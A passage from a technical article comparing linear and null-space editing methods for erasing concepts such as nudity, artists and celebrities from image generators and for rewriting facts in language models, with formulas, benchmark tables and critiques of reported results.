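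The short list also causes a small technical problem because SPEED's formula uses the empty prompt twice, first in the retained set and again as an equality constraint. The first use removes it from the free directions, so the second makes a matrix in the formula non-invertible. Li and colleagues fix this by adding half an identity matrix. Algebraically, the edit still preserves the empty prompt's output exactly, but the start token's only approximately.

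Erasing nudity with SPEED changed ordinary pictures a good deal. The FID on captions was 37.8, compared with 20.4 after erasing Van Gogh, 30.0 after ten celebrities and 39.2 after fifty. If the settings were the same, erasing nudity alone changed ordinary pictures about as much as erasing fifty celebrities. This may be because there was no proper retained list, or because many captions describe people, whose embeddings may lie close to the target's. The CLIP score on captions fell only from 26.5 to 26.3, so the pictures still matched their text.

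### How much nudity did the edits remove?

The table has no row for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much any method removed. But Gong and colleagues generated one picture for each of the 4,703 prompts, and NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts with the unedited model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the result from Li and colleagues, who report detections in 24 percent of UCE's pictures with the same detector at the same threshold. Even if every detection came from a different picture, UCE's 186 would be in only 4 percent of the pictures, and the unedited model's 646 in 14 percent. Li and colleagues probably used a selection of prompts with more sexual content or counted differently.

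The counts also include feet, bellies and armpits, which few people would object to and which make up 342 of the 646 detections. Detections of female breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 258 to 56 with UCE (78 percent) and to 12 with RECE (95 percent). Across all detections, the reductions were 71 percent with UCE and 90 percent with RECE.

Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data, still produced 485 detections. The older model produced far fewer after a UCE edit, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

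All of these figures come from prompts that nobody wrote to defeat an edit, and the linear edits generally do worse against adversarial prompts.

### Several directions for one concept

If one embedding covers too little of a concept, one remedy is to use several. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose such a method, SAFER, in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*. It uses textual inversion to learn a token for what a reference picture shows. It then puts the token into many prompts, finds the strongest direction $u_1$ among their embeddings, and builds the projection $I-u_1u_1^\top$ into the cross-attention weights. The projection works like a single round of INLP. Repeating the process with other reference pictures gives more directions.

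Learning a direction from pictures can help erase a style that the prompt does not name. Chen and colleagues computed a direction from prompts containing "Claude Monet", and it erased his style when the prompt named him but not when it mentioned his painting *Impression, Sunrise*. For the prompt with the painting's title, a direction learned from one picture of water lilies still left traces of the style, but one learned from several pictures removed them. The evidence is a few example images.

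On I2P prompts with a high nudity score, NudeNet detected 376 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model, 143 after UCE, 29 after MACE and 22 after SAFER. The difference between MACE and SAFER is small enough to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues did not measure collateral change in this test.

They did measure it for objects, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. The table gives CLIP's classification accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten erased classes.

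| Method | Erased class | Synonyms of the erased class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 |
| UCE | 13.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 |
| SAFER | 8.2 | 8.0 | 91.1 |

SAFER's erasure generalizes to synonyms much better than UCE's, but it lowers accuracy on the other classes by 7.5 points, while UCE barely lowers it. SAFER's effect on the other classes also depends on which class is erased. Their accuracy fell to 86.4 percent when SAFER erased "cat", which has five other animals among the ten classes, but only to 96.4 percent when it erased "airplane", as one would expect if a broader target overlaps more with its neighbours.

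The algebra shows why. Suppose an edit removes $k$ perpendicular directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$ from every input. A harmless embedding $v$ of length 1 then loses a part of length

$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}(u_j\cdot v)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The loss never shrinks as the subspace grows, because each new direction adds a non-negative term. If "swimmer" has a cosine of 0.2 with the first direction and 0.5 with the second, removing the first takes away a part of length 0.2, and removing both takes away one of length 0.54.

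A null-space edit can protect "swimmer" by adding it to the retained concepts, but the retained span then overlaps linearly with the target subspace. The size of the update depends on the target direction with the smallest part outside the retained span, and enlarging the target subspace can shrink that part but never increase it. If that part reaches zero, the span condition rules out erasing the whole target subspace.

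SAFER's directions may overlap with harmless concepts more than necessary. Its published algorithm takes the strongest direction without subtracting the mean, so that direction probably lies close to the mean of the prompts. The mean contains the concept, but also everything else the prompts share, such as their common wording. Subtracting the mean of matching prompts that lack the concept might reduce this overlap, whereas subtracting the mean of the same prompts would remove the concept too. SAFER also multiplies its projections, which can leave part of a direction in place when the directions are not perpendicular.

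### Blocked guidance and lowered likelihood

After an edit, a model may produce no nude figures because prompts no longer lead it to draw them, or because it has lost the ability to draw them. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two similar mechanisms. An edit can interfere with how text guides the image, or it can reduce the likelihood that the model draws the concept at all, even without a prompt.

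The formula that image generators use at each denoising step makes the distinction concrete. Let $z$ be the unfinished picture, $p$ the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt and $\epsilon$ the model's estimate of the noise. The sampler uses

$$\epsilon(z,\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon(z,p)-\epsilon(z,\varnothing)\big),$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the guidance and was 7.5 in the tests by Li and colleagues. The first term is what the model would do without any text. The bracket is the pull of the prompt.

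A null-space edit that keeps the outputs for the empty prompt exactly fixed cannot change the first term. It can only change the bracket, so it is the kind of edit that blocks guidance. If the empty prompt is the anchor, a perfectly redirected prompt has a bracket of zero, and the model generates images as if it had no prompt. This fits the landscapes that Gong and colleagues saw for the word "nudity" after a UCE edit with the same anchor. But a prompt whose words overlap little with the target still guides the model almost as strongly as before, and what the model generates without a prompt does not change.

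Reducing the likelihood would suit an implicit concept better, since it would not depend on the prompt's wording. But the likelihood term contributes to every image the model generates, so changing it can affect them all. The experiments of Lu, Kriplani and colleagues are broadly consistent with this reasoning. UCE behaved like a method that blocks guidance, and it left traces of the concept. Methods that lower the likelihood removed concepts more thoroughly but did more harm to unrelated ones. The two groups were not sharply separated, as several methods looked thorough in one test and weak in another. In a separate study, *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) concluded that UCE and Erased Stable Diffusion suppress concepts without fully eliminating them.

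### Violence, bias and freedom

Nudity is probably the easiest implicit concept to measure, because a detector can count body parts. I2P also covers violence, self-harm and shocking content, but Gong, Li, Chen and their colleagues used it only to score nudity. We can infer little from their results about how well linear edits would handle the rest of the benchmark.

*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) reports results for all of I2P. It tested two ways of steering a model with written instructions during image generation. Both strongly reduced inappropriate content in every model, though some prompts still often produced it. Neither technique changes the model's weights, so these results don't show how well linear edits would work.

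The target itself is hard to describe. Schramowski and colleagues defined inappropriate content for their steering method with a list of 20 terms, including "hate", "suffering", "blood", "theft" and "weapons". A linear edit that targeted each term would need up to 20 directions, and each term is also linked to harmless images. Blood appears in medical pictures, weapons in museums and suffering in a great deal of religious art.

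Linear edits have had some testing on social bias. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to make a model draw men and women in more equal numbers for named professions. That is an easier case than violence, because the prompt names the profession, so the edit has an embedding to act on. The nationality prompts are harder, because an engineer would have to weaken one association of "japanese" and keep everything else the word contributes to a picture.

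These studies include no measurements for most other abstract concepts. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested ten objects and three styles, and explicitly left out ideas such as violence. They add that the ideal result is often unclear, since erasing Van Gogh might or might not be meant to affect the related style of Edvard Munch. For violence, someone would first have to decide whether boxing matches, battle paintings and news photographs should be affected. Otherwise the same changed picture could count as successful erasure or as collateral change. Li and colleagues name freedom and the Día de los Muertos as examples of abstract and cultural concepts on which their method "remains less explored". None of the studies described here tests a linear edit on an emotion such as fear.

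## Thousands of edits to facts in language models

Engineers use null-space edits to correct facts in language models. Facts suit large-scale tests because a program can take thousands of them from a data set, edit each one and check the result by comparing two probabilities. Unlike a list of protected celebrities or styles, which a person can read through, the retained set for facts can only be a sample, because nobody can list every fact encoded in a language model. The engineer protects that sample and relies on it to represent the rest.

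### Writing a fact into a layer

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. If $h$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward block, the block computes

$$k=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h),\qquad v=Wk,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate. Editing methods treat $W$ as a store in which the key $k$ identifies a subject and the value $v$ holds what the model has learned about it. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the relevant key arises at the last token of the subject, and later layers turn its value into the answer "Paris". These keys and values are separate from those of the cross-attention layers, but the edit again acts on a plain matrix multiplication.

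The choice of layer comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who introduced the editing method ROME in 2022. They added noise to the input, restored the model's internal states piece by piece and recorded where this recovered the right answer. The results pointed to feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers. In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) object that Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers at once but attributed the effect only to the middle one.

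To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, an editor first uses gradient descent to find a value $v_1$ that makes the model answer "Rome". ROME then changes $W$ so that the subject's key $k_1$ returns this value. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the update as

$$\Delta=\frac{(v_1-Wk_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1}.$$

As with single-target edits to image models, every other key $k$ moves along the same line, here by a fraction $k_1\cdot k/\lVert k_1\rVert^2$ of the full distance.

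MEMIT, the successor from 2023, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It stores the new facts' keys in a matrix $K_1$ and their desired values in $V_1$. A third matrix, $K_0$, holds the keys of 100,000 statements sampled from Wikipedia. With $R=V_1-WK_1$ for the changes still to make, the update is

$$\Delta=RK_1^\top\big(K_1K_1^\top+\lambda K_0K_0^\top\big)^{-1}.$$

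This is the same least-squares edit, with sampled knowledge as the retained set and $\lambda$ as the weight on protecting it. Suresh and Hariharan say MEMIT has no term that protects old knowledge, but the other papers on these methods all include one.

### AlphaEdit's projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the protective penalty with a projection. They take the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ whose eigenvalues are below 0.01, make them the columns of a matrix $U$, and form $P=UU^\top$. The update is then

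$$\Delta=RK_1^\top P\big(K_pK_p^\top P+K_1K_1^\top P+I\big)^{-1},$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of all earlier edits. The factor $P$ confines the update to directions that the sampled keys barely use. The identity matrix penalises large updates, and the term with $K_p$ penalises damage to earlier edits without forbidding it.

The sample usually leaves no exact null space, as with the long list of artistic styles, because the keys have too few coordinates. Those of GPT-2 XL, for example, have only 6,400. The projector depends only on the sample, so the engineer computes it once per model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Eskandar and colleagues took about 56 hours to collect the statistics on one graphics processor.

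The main tests involved 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using two data sets. CounterFact contains false statements to write into the model, and ZsRE contains questions and answers. On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A second measure applies the same test to paraphrases, and a third checks that the model still answers correctly about neighbouring subjects, such as the Louvre after an edit about the Eiffel Tower. The table gives the CounterFact results in percent.

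| Model | Edited facts, MEMIT | Edited facts, AlphaEdit | Paraphrases, MEMIT | Paraphrases, AlphaEdit | Neighbours, unedited | Neighbours, MEMIT | Neighbours, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.7 | 99.5 | 85.8 | 94.0 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| GPT-J | 98.6 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 83.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.7 | 98.9 | 64.7 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on every measure, but the gain varied greatly between models. It also lost 22 points on neighbouring facts in Llama 3, so the projection did not fully protect general knowledge. Those facts may have been missing from the sample, or their keys may extend into directions below the cut-off.

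The paper reports an average gain of 36.7 percent, described in the abstract as the gain from adding the projection to most existing methods but in the introduction as the gain over the best competing methods. The detailed results give other numbers. AlphaEdit outperformed the best competitor by 12.5 percent on edited facts and 16.8 percent on paraphrases. Adding the projection to three existing methods improved their editing scores by 28.2 percent and their general abilities by 42.7 percent.

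Fang and colleagues also tested general abilities, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, after up to 3,000 edits. Llama 3 kept its original scores with AlphaEdit, but with the competing methods its scores had fallen close to zero after 2,000 edits.

### Up to 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit with the published code, obtained nearly the same success rates after 2,000 edits, and then continued to 10,000. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact edits that succeeded.

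| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

A score near 50 percent means the model ranks the new answer above the old one about as often as chance would. Suresh and Hariharan conclude that AlphaEdit is stable up to 3,000 edits and degrades after about 5,000. They suggest that the null space may fill up at that point.

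The results at 5,000 edits are suspicious, however, because four models of different sizes and designs all scored within one point of each other, and GPT-J's score then recovered almost completely even though the edits were cumulative. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether that recovery is real. Other laboratories did not see the same drop in the two GPT models. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) reports 97.1 percent success for AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL after 5,000 edits. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports 95.9 percent after 5,000 edits made to GPT-J one at a time, by a stricter measure that requires the new answer to be the model's top-ranked output.

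The decline of Llama 3 is better established. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports 66.8 percent success after 10,000 edits, close to the 69.4 percent in the table. Llama 3's general abilities also fell in the reproduction. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1 over 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, fell sharply after about 5,000. The number of edits a model can take therefore depends on the model, and there is no good evidence for a common limit at 5,000.

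Suresh and Hariharan also found that the models wrote incoherent text. The success rates do not reflect this because they only compare probabilities. The published code may be partly responsible, because its text generator processes prompts of different lengths together and may misalign the stored context of the longer ones. Even the unedited Llama 3 scored only 3.6 for consistency, compared with 24.1 in the original paper, so editing cannot have caused the whole problem. With a standard generator, the unedited model's scores moved closer to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. It is still unclear whether the edits or another fault in the code caused this.

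AlphaEdit transferred well to Qwen2.5, with 99.8 percent success after 2,000 edits, but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Phi-3 did not reliably rank "Paris" above "Berlin" even before editing, which suggests a fault in loading or testing the model. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the Gemma 2 failure to a normalisation step after the feed-forward block, which might invalidate the null-space method's assumptions. That step could keep the new value from having its intended effect. But it cannot undo the protection of existing keys, because if the block's output for a protected key stays the same, so does the normalised output.

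### Leakage through the weak directions

Liu and colleagues measured how much AlphaEdit's accumulated updates changed the outputs for the sampled keys. With an exact null space, this change would be zero. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, it kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's, even though AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge with a hard constraint and MEMIT uses only a penalty.

This can happen because AlphaEdit's projection protects strong directions perfectly but leaves weak ones almost unprotected, whereas MEMIT protects every direction in proportion to how much the sample uses it. For example, $K_0K_0^\top$ might have an eigenvalue just under 0.02, the cut-off that Liu and colleagues use, in some direction. If an update changes the output by a vector $z$ for each unit of input in that direction, MEMIT's penalty is about $\lambda\times0.02\times\lVert z\rVert^2$, or $300\lVert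 z\rVert^2$ with their usual weight of $\lambda=15{,}000$. AlphaEdit's general penalty on size is only $\lVert z\rVert^2$ in the original formula and $10\lVert z\rVert^2$ in Liu and colleagues' version.

The truncation bound from the section on artistic styles limits the damage from one update, but the damage from thousands of updates can add up. Each update may also have to be large, because it acts only through the small part of the new key that lies in the weak directions.

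BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty inside the projected problem, which discourages leakage through the weak directions. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the retained set and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits. The next table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the model ranked the new answer first after 300, 5,000 and 10,000 single edits. All three methods, including MEMIT, penalised damage to earlier edits.

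| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 97.0 / 85.3 / 0.0 | 98.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 98.0 / 90.3 / 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 97.8 / 74.5 / 27.2 | 98.9 / 95.9 / 82.6 | 98.8 / 96.6 / 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 / 87.1 / 0.0 | 97.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 89.0 / 73.2 |

At 5,000 edits, MEMIT far outperformed AlphaEdit on two of the three models. This result also casts doubt on the original comparison, in which MEMIT had already failed on Llama 3 after 2,000 edits. Fang and colleagues include the term that protects earlier edits in their formula for MEMIT, but the gap between the two studies suggests that their runs may have omitted it. Liu and colleagues found that after 2,000 edits to Llama 3, success was 95.6 percent with protection for earlier edits and zero without it. Part of AlphaEdit's reported advantage may therefore come from protecting earlier edits rather than from the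 null space.

Liu and colleagues explain why this memory also protects unedited knowledge. Without it, successive updates repeatedly change the same directions, and their sum grows. They prove that the sum is smaller when each edit accounts for earlier ones, assuming that the individual updates do not point in opposing directions. A smaller sum also lowers the upper limit that the truncation bound places on leakage.

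On Llama 3, dropping either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced success to zero after 5,000 CounterFact edits. On GPT-J, dropping either one lowered it by less than one point. However, GPT-J is a poor test of lost general ability because its MMLU score of about 25 percent is close to chance on four-option questions.

### Keeping the protected set up to date

AlphaEdit computes its projector from the original model and does not update it as the model changes. Sugawara and Okada point out that editing lower layers alters the vectors from which higher layers compute their keys. After many edits, the projector in an upper layer thus protects keys that the model may no longer produce. With an exact null space, the keys for sampled statements would stay the same, because the lower layers would pass on the same outputs as before. Leakage changes those outputs, and even an exact null space would not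 protect statements outside the sample.

Earlier edits are a separate problem because the sample did not include them. Lyu and colleagues edited Llama 3 one fact at a time and retested the first 100 facts after 2,000 edits. Under AlphaEdit, accuracy had fallen by 53 percent for the original wording and 34 percent for paraphrases. Under EvoEdit, their own method, it had fallen by 2 and 7 percent.

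EvoEdit moves each finished edit into the protected set. If the columns of $Q_t$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the part of the new keys that lies in the free directions, it updates the projector by

$$P_t=P_{t-1}-Q_tQ_t^\top.$$

The next edit cannot change the outputs for those keys, apart from small components that the method discards for numerical stability. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, 98.3 percent of EvoEdit's edits succeeded, compared with 66.8 percent for AlphaEdit. But the dimensions run out, as they do when erasing many names. On GPT-2 XL, no linear method could protect more than 6,400 independent facts exactly.

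Lyu and colleagues present EvoEdit as a remedy for "null-space drift", which they measure by the size of $PK_p$. This size grows partly because every edit adds columns to $K_p$, even if the null space does not move. An exact EvoEdit update makes the size zero by construction. The accuracy of the first 100 facts is therefore much better evidence for the method than the drift measurements.

LOKI avoids the sample by using the null space of $W$. In Llama 3, $W$ maps 14,336 coordinates to 4,096, so it ignores at least 10,240 directions, and LOKI confines its updates to these. For each fact, it also chooses which layers to edit. Eskandar and colleagues justify the choice of directions with a theorem that $W$ ignores any direction absent from all the training keys. The theorem assumes that the random weights from before training have no lasting effect. Even under that assumption, preserving existing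 outputs requires the converse, that every direction $W$ ignores is absent from the keys. Otherwise, a key can have a component in a direction that $W$ ignores, and an edit in that direction can change the output for that key.

LOKI therefore has no exact guarantee, but it outperformed AlphaEdit after 1,000 single edits to Llama 3 on ZsRE. It scored 0.91 on edited facts and 0.88 on unrelated ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.65 for AlphaEdit. Removing the projection lowered LOKI's score on unrelated facts to 0.49. Eskandar and colleagues found that the directions LOKI uses are closer to AlphaEdit's null space than random directions are, which may explain why LOKI preserves as much as it does.

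Sugawara and Okada consider several institutions, such as hospitals, that edit copies of one model and want to combine their updates without sharing the edits themselves. Each institution's update has the form $\Delta_i=D_iP$, so with an exact projector it preserves the sampled keys. An existing merging rule multiplies each update on the right by a weight matrix $M_i$ before adding them. The merged update then changes the sampled outputs by

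$$\sum_i D_iPM_iK_0,$$

which need not be zero, because $M_i$ can turn protected keys towards the free directions. In a test with ten participants and 500 edits each, about 14 percent of the merged update, by size, fell outside the null space. Success on edited facts dropped from 97.1 to 79.7 percent, and accuracy on neighbouring facts from 64.4 to 60.2 percent.

A plain average would keep the protection, because scaling a vector does not change its direction. FedAlphaEdit instead has each participant share a summary of how its keys occupy the free directions. From these summaries, the server can compute exactly the update that editing all the facts together would have given, provided that everyone starts from the same model state. That condition holds only approximately when the edits cover several layers, but the method restored accuracy on neighbouring facts to the level of joint editing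 and closed most of the gap in edit success.

### Does a changed fact reach its consequences?

If an engineer edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place it in Italy and stop listing it among the sights of Paris. Otherwise, its answers will contradict each other. Such connected facts are entangled in the ordinary sense of the word, and here the engineer wants the change to spread to all of them.

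Paraphrases are the easiest case. In the original test on Llama 3, AlphaEdit's edits carried over to 94 percent of them. By the stricter first-choice measure of Liu and colleagues, they carried over to 71.5 percent after 300 edits, although 97.3 percent of the edits themselves had succeeded. MEMIT, which has no null-space constraint, scored 61.0 percent on the same paraphrases, so the constraint is unlikely to be what stops edits from carrying over.

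Eskandar and colleagues ran a harder test, on GPT-J, of whether edits carry over to text that differs from the editing material. The unedited model scored 0.21, and scores were still low after 75 edits with every kind of method: 0.28 with AlphaEdit, 0.32 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.36 with LOKI and 0.38 with WISE, which trains a separate memory. LOKI also changes a weight matrix under a null-space constraint, so neither the linear update nor the constraint can fully explain why AlphaEdit scored lower than LOKI. Unlike this test, MQuAKE tests chains of reasoning, using questions that combine several facts. Fang and colleagues included it among their additional experiments, but their main results come from CounterFact and ZsRE.

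Nonlinear storage does not by itself help an edit carry over to paraphrases. GRACE stores new facts in a codebook and applies one only when the input closely matches its entry. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, GRACE scored 1.00 on the edited questions but only 0.37 on paraphrases, about the level of an unedited model. AlphaEdit scored 0.88 on the paraphrases. A linear map gives similar outputs for similar keys, which damages neighbouring facts but helps an edit work for other wordings.

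The main obstacle seems to be that the edit stores the fact in one place. A question that mentions the Eiffel Tower produces much the same subject key as the edited prompt, so it retrieves the new value, and later layers may infer that the tower is in Italy. The prompt "The most famous landmark in Paris is" never produces that key. Its answer depends on what the model stores under "Paris", and if the protected sample contains the key for "Paris", the constraint preserves the outdated answer. A nonlinear edit under the same instructions would also preserve it. A linear edit could change it if the engineer listed the reversed statement as a second edit and removed its key from the protected sample, provided that enough of that key lay outside the span of the remaining keys.

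Editing several facts about one subject is also difficult. The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" are identical through the end of the subject, so the subject's key is the same in both. No function of that key, linear or not, can return different values for the two prompts. A single value would have to contain both new facts, which separate edits do not ensure. Liu and colleagues name repeated edits to one subject as a limitation of their method.

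Placing the edit at the last token of the prompt would let the key reflect the relation as well as the subject. When Liu and colleagues tried this on Llama 3, success after 300 edits fell from 96.8 to 54.7 percent, and after 2,000 edits the model no longer worked. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", and their keys overlap so much that the edits interfere with one another. Linearity may well be part of the problem, because a nonlinear function could respond differently to similar keys.

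## Edits that switch on only for the target concept

A gate lets an edit respond differently to similar inputs. It compares the input with the target concept and returns a number between zero and one. The model then multiplies the edit by that number. If erasure damages other concepts because the edit is linear, adding a gate should reduce the damage.

### A gate in two dimensions

With a weight change $\Delta$ and a gate $g$, the layer turns an input $v$ into

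$$Wv+g(v)\,\Delta v,\qquad g(v)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(s(v)-\beta)/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $s(v)$ measures how similar the input is to the target, $\beta$ is the threshold, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the switch more abrupt. An ordinary weight edit is the case where $g$ is always one.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, no linear edit could move the target and spare both the retained concept and the unlisted neighbour. The table shows the effect of gating the same update by the cosine with the target, with $\beta=0.98$ and $\tau=0.005$. The last row adds a second embedding of the target, from a different prompt.

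| Embedding | Role | Cosine with target | Distance moved, linear edit | Gate | Distance moved, gated edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | retained, and anchor | 0.80 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | target | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | unlisted neighbour | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0.92, 0.38) | target in another prompt | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The gate spares the neighbour and erases the target, but it misses the target's second embedding, which the linear edit moves almost exactly to the anchor. A slightly lower threshold and a sharper switch would catch this embedding and still spare the neighbour. But no threshold on this similarity would work if the target's embedding in some prompt were further from the original than the neighbour is. GRACE, the codebook method for language models, had the same problem. It learned the edited questions perfectly but missed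 most paraphrases of them.

All the embeddings in the table have length one, so their cosine with the target is a linear function of the embedding. The gate is therefore a linear classifier that turns the edit on or off. Its success here is evidence of linear overlap, not nonlinear entanglement, because a linear function can distinguish the target from the other embeddings even though a linear edit cannot change the target without changing them. A gate could also change the forbidden pair of a child and a cigarette while sparing the three permitted prompts. But it would fail on two concepts whose embeddings form concentric circles, because the cosine ignores length.

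### Gated rank-one editing

Gated edits of this kind came from work on adding concepts. Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, taught Stable Diffusion new concepts, such as a user's own teddy bear, from a handful of pictures. They applied ROME's rank-one update to the cross-attention layers, giving the bear the keys of an ordinary teddy and learning new values for it. When they summed the updates for several separately learned concepts, the pictures had visible flaws even if the prompt named only one of the concepts.

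They point out that a rank-one update already contains a gate, but a linear one. If $i$ is the embedding of the new concept and $C$ is a fixed symmetric matrix, the update acts on an input $e$ in proportion to

$$s(e)=\frac{i^\top C^{-1}e}{i^\top C^{-1}i}.$$

An input with $s=0.5$ therefore receives half the update. With the sigmoid settings Tewel and colleagues used in training ($\beta=0.75$, $\tau=0.1$), the gate is only 0.08 for that input and 0.92 for an input that fully matches the concept.

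The published formula is not directly suitable for erasure because it gates only half of the edit. With $o$ as the new output for the concept, the layer returns

$$W\big(e-s(e)\,i\big)+g(e)\,o .$$

When the gate is closed, the edit still removes the input's component along $i$ without replacing it. In the plane, with $C$ as the identity matrix and $i$ as the target, the neighbour would move by 0.96, further than under the linear edit. An erasure method needs to gate the removal as well.

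Tewel and colleagues could also adjust the threshold after training. Lowering it made the learned concept more prominent. They attribute this to the text encoder spreading the concept over several tokens. A gate that opens only for the concept's own word would therefore miss some of the concept's information, as a UCE edit of "ball" misses "golf".

### Must a linear edit damage other concepts?

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason for adding gates to an erasure method. In *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, they argue that updating the cross-attention layers is equivalent to adding linear modules, and that such updates may fail to preserve a diverse set of other concepts. The equivalence is immediate for the key and value matrices, since $W'e=We+(W'-W)e$, and it holds whether one solves for the new matrix or trains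 it.

What follows from this depends on how much change the engineer will tolerate. If the other concepts span the whole embedding space and none of them may change at all, the span condition rules out every edit. If small changes are acceptable, the limit is much looser. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $ee^\top$ over the embeddings to be preserved, and suppose it is invertible. Among all updates that give the target $c$ the required output change $b$, the smallest possible mean squared change to the preserved embeddings' outputs is

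$$\min_{\Delta c=b}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta e\rVert^2=\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}.$$

Averaged over the preserved embeddings, the denominator $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$ equals the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$, which is the number of dimensions. If the target is typical of these embeddings and there are 768 dimensions, the preserved embeddings' outputs need to move by a root mean square of only $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 3.6 percent, of the target's change. For $T$ such targets, with output changes of equal size and embeddings that are perpendicular after rescaling by $\Sigma$, the figure is $\sqrt{T/768}$, which is 11 percent for ten targets and 36 percent for a hundred.

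Linearity alone therefore does not prevent selective erasure of one concept, but erasing many concepts with a linear edit does more damage to the preserved ones. The average damage can also be low even when a few close neighbours are severely affected. The calculation covers only the edited layer's output, and later layers may shrink or amplify the change. A gate avoids the bound altogether if it stays near zero for nearly all the preserved embeddings. This gives Lee and colleagues a sound reason to use one, but it does not prove that linear edits must fail.

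In the nudity test by Li and colleagues, Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) erased more than SPEED but changed ordinary pictures more. CPE also uses adversarial training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the gate.

### SPM with and without its gate

SPM, which Mengyao Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a small LoRA module for the target and, during generation, scales the module by the similarity between the prompt and the target. Li and colleagues tested this gate directly by running SPM on the celebrity benchmark with the gate and with the scale fixed at one. Each cell gives the results for 10, 50 and 100 erased names.

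| Method | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | CLIP score on captions | FID on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM with its gate | 51.8 / 0 / 0 | 26.4 / 26.3 / 25.2 | 48 / 53 / 63 |
| SPM without its gate | 5.1 / 0 / 0 | 26.4 / 16.2 / 14.3 | 52 / 171 / 246 |
| SPEED (no gate) | 89.1 / 88.5 / 85.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 26.2 | 30 / 39 / 45 |

With ten names, the gated version preserved ten times as many of the other celebrities as the ungated one, but the gate made little difference to ordinary captions. With fifty or a hundred names, the gate kept captions usable but preserved none of the other celebrities. The caption scores show that the gated version failed only on some prompts, including those for celebrities, although Li and colleagues say the model collapsed in both versions with this many names.

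One possible reason is that prompts for different celebrities resemble each other, so every gate opens slightly. Suppose each module has a gate of 0.05 for a retained celebrity and 0.001 for an ordinary caption, and the modules all push the output in the same direction. The combined effect of a hundred modules is then 5 times that of one fully open module for the celebrity, and 0.1 times for the caption. Gating each module separately reduces the accumulated damage but doesn't prevent it. Letting only the best-matching module act might prevent it, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

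The gate also helped in smaller tests with cartoon characters. The next table gives the mean FID for Pikachu and Hello Kitty after erasing Snoopy alone, Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, or those two and SpongeBob.

| Method | One character | Two characters | Three characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM with its gate | 25.4 | 33.4 | 42.1 |
| SPM without its gate | 34.2 | 55.7 | 75.8 |
| UCE | 23.5 | 27.6 | 33.7 |
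| SPEED | 19.3 | 25.4 | 23.8 |

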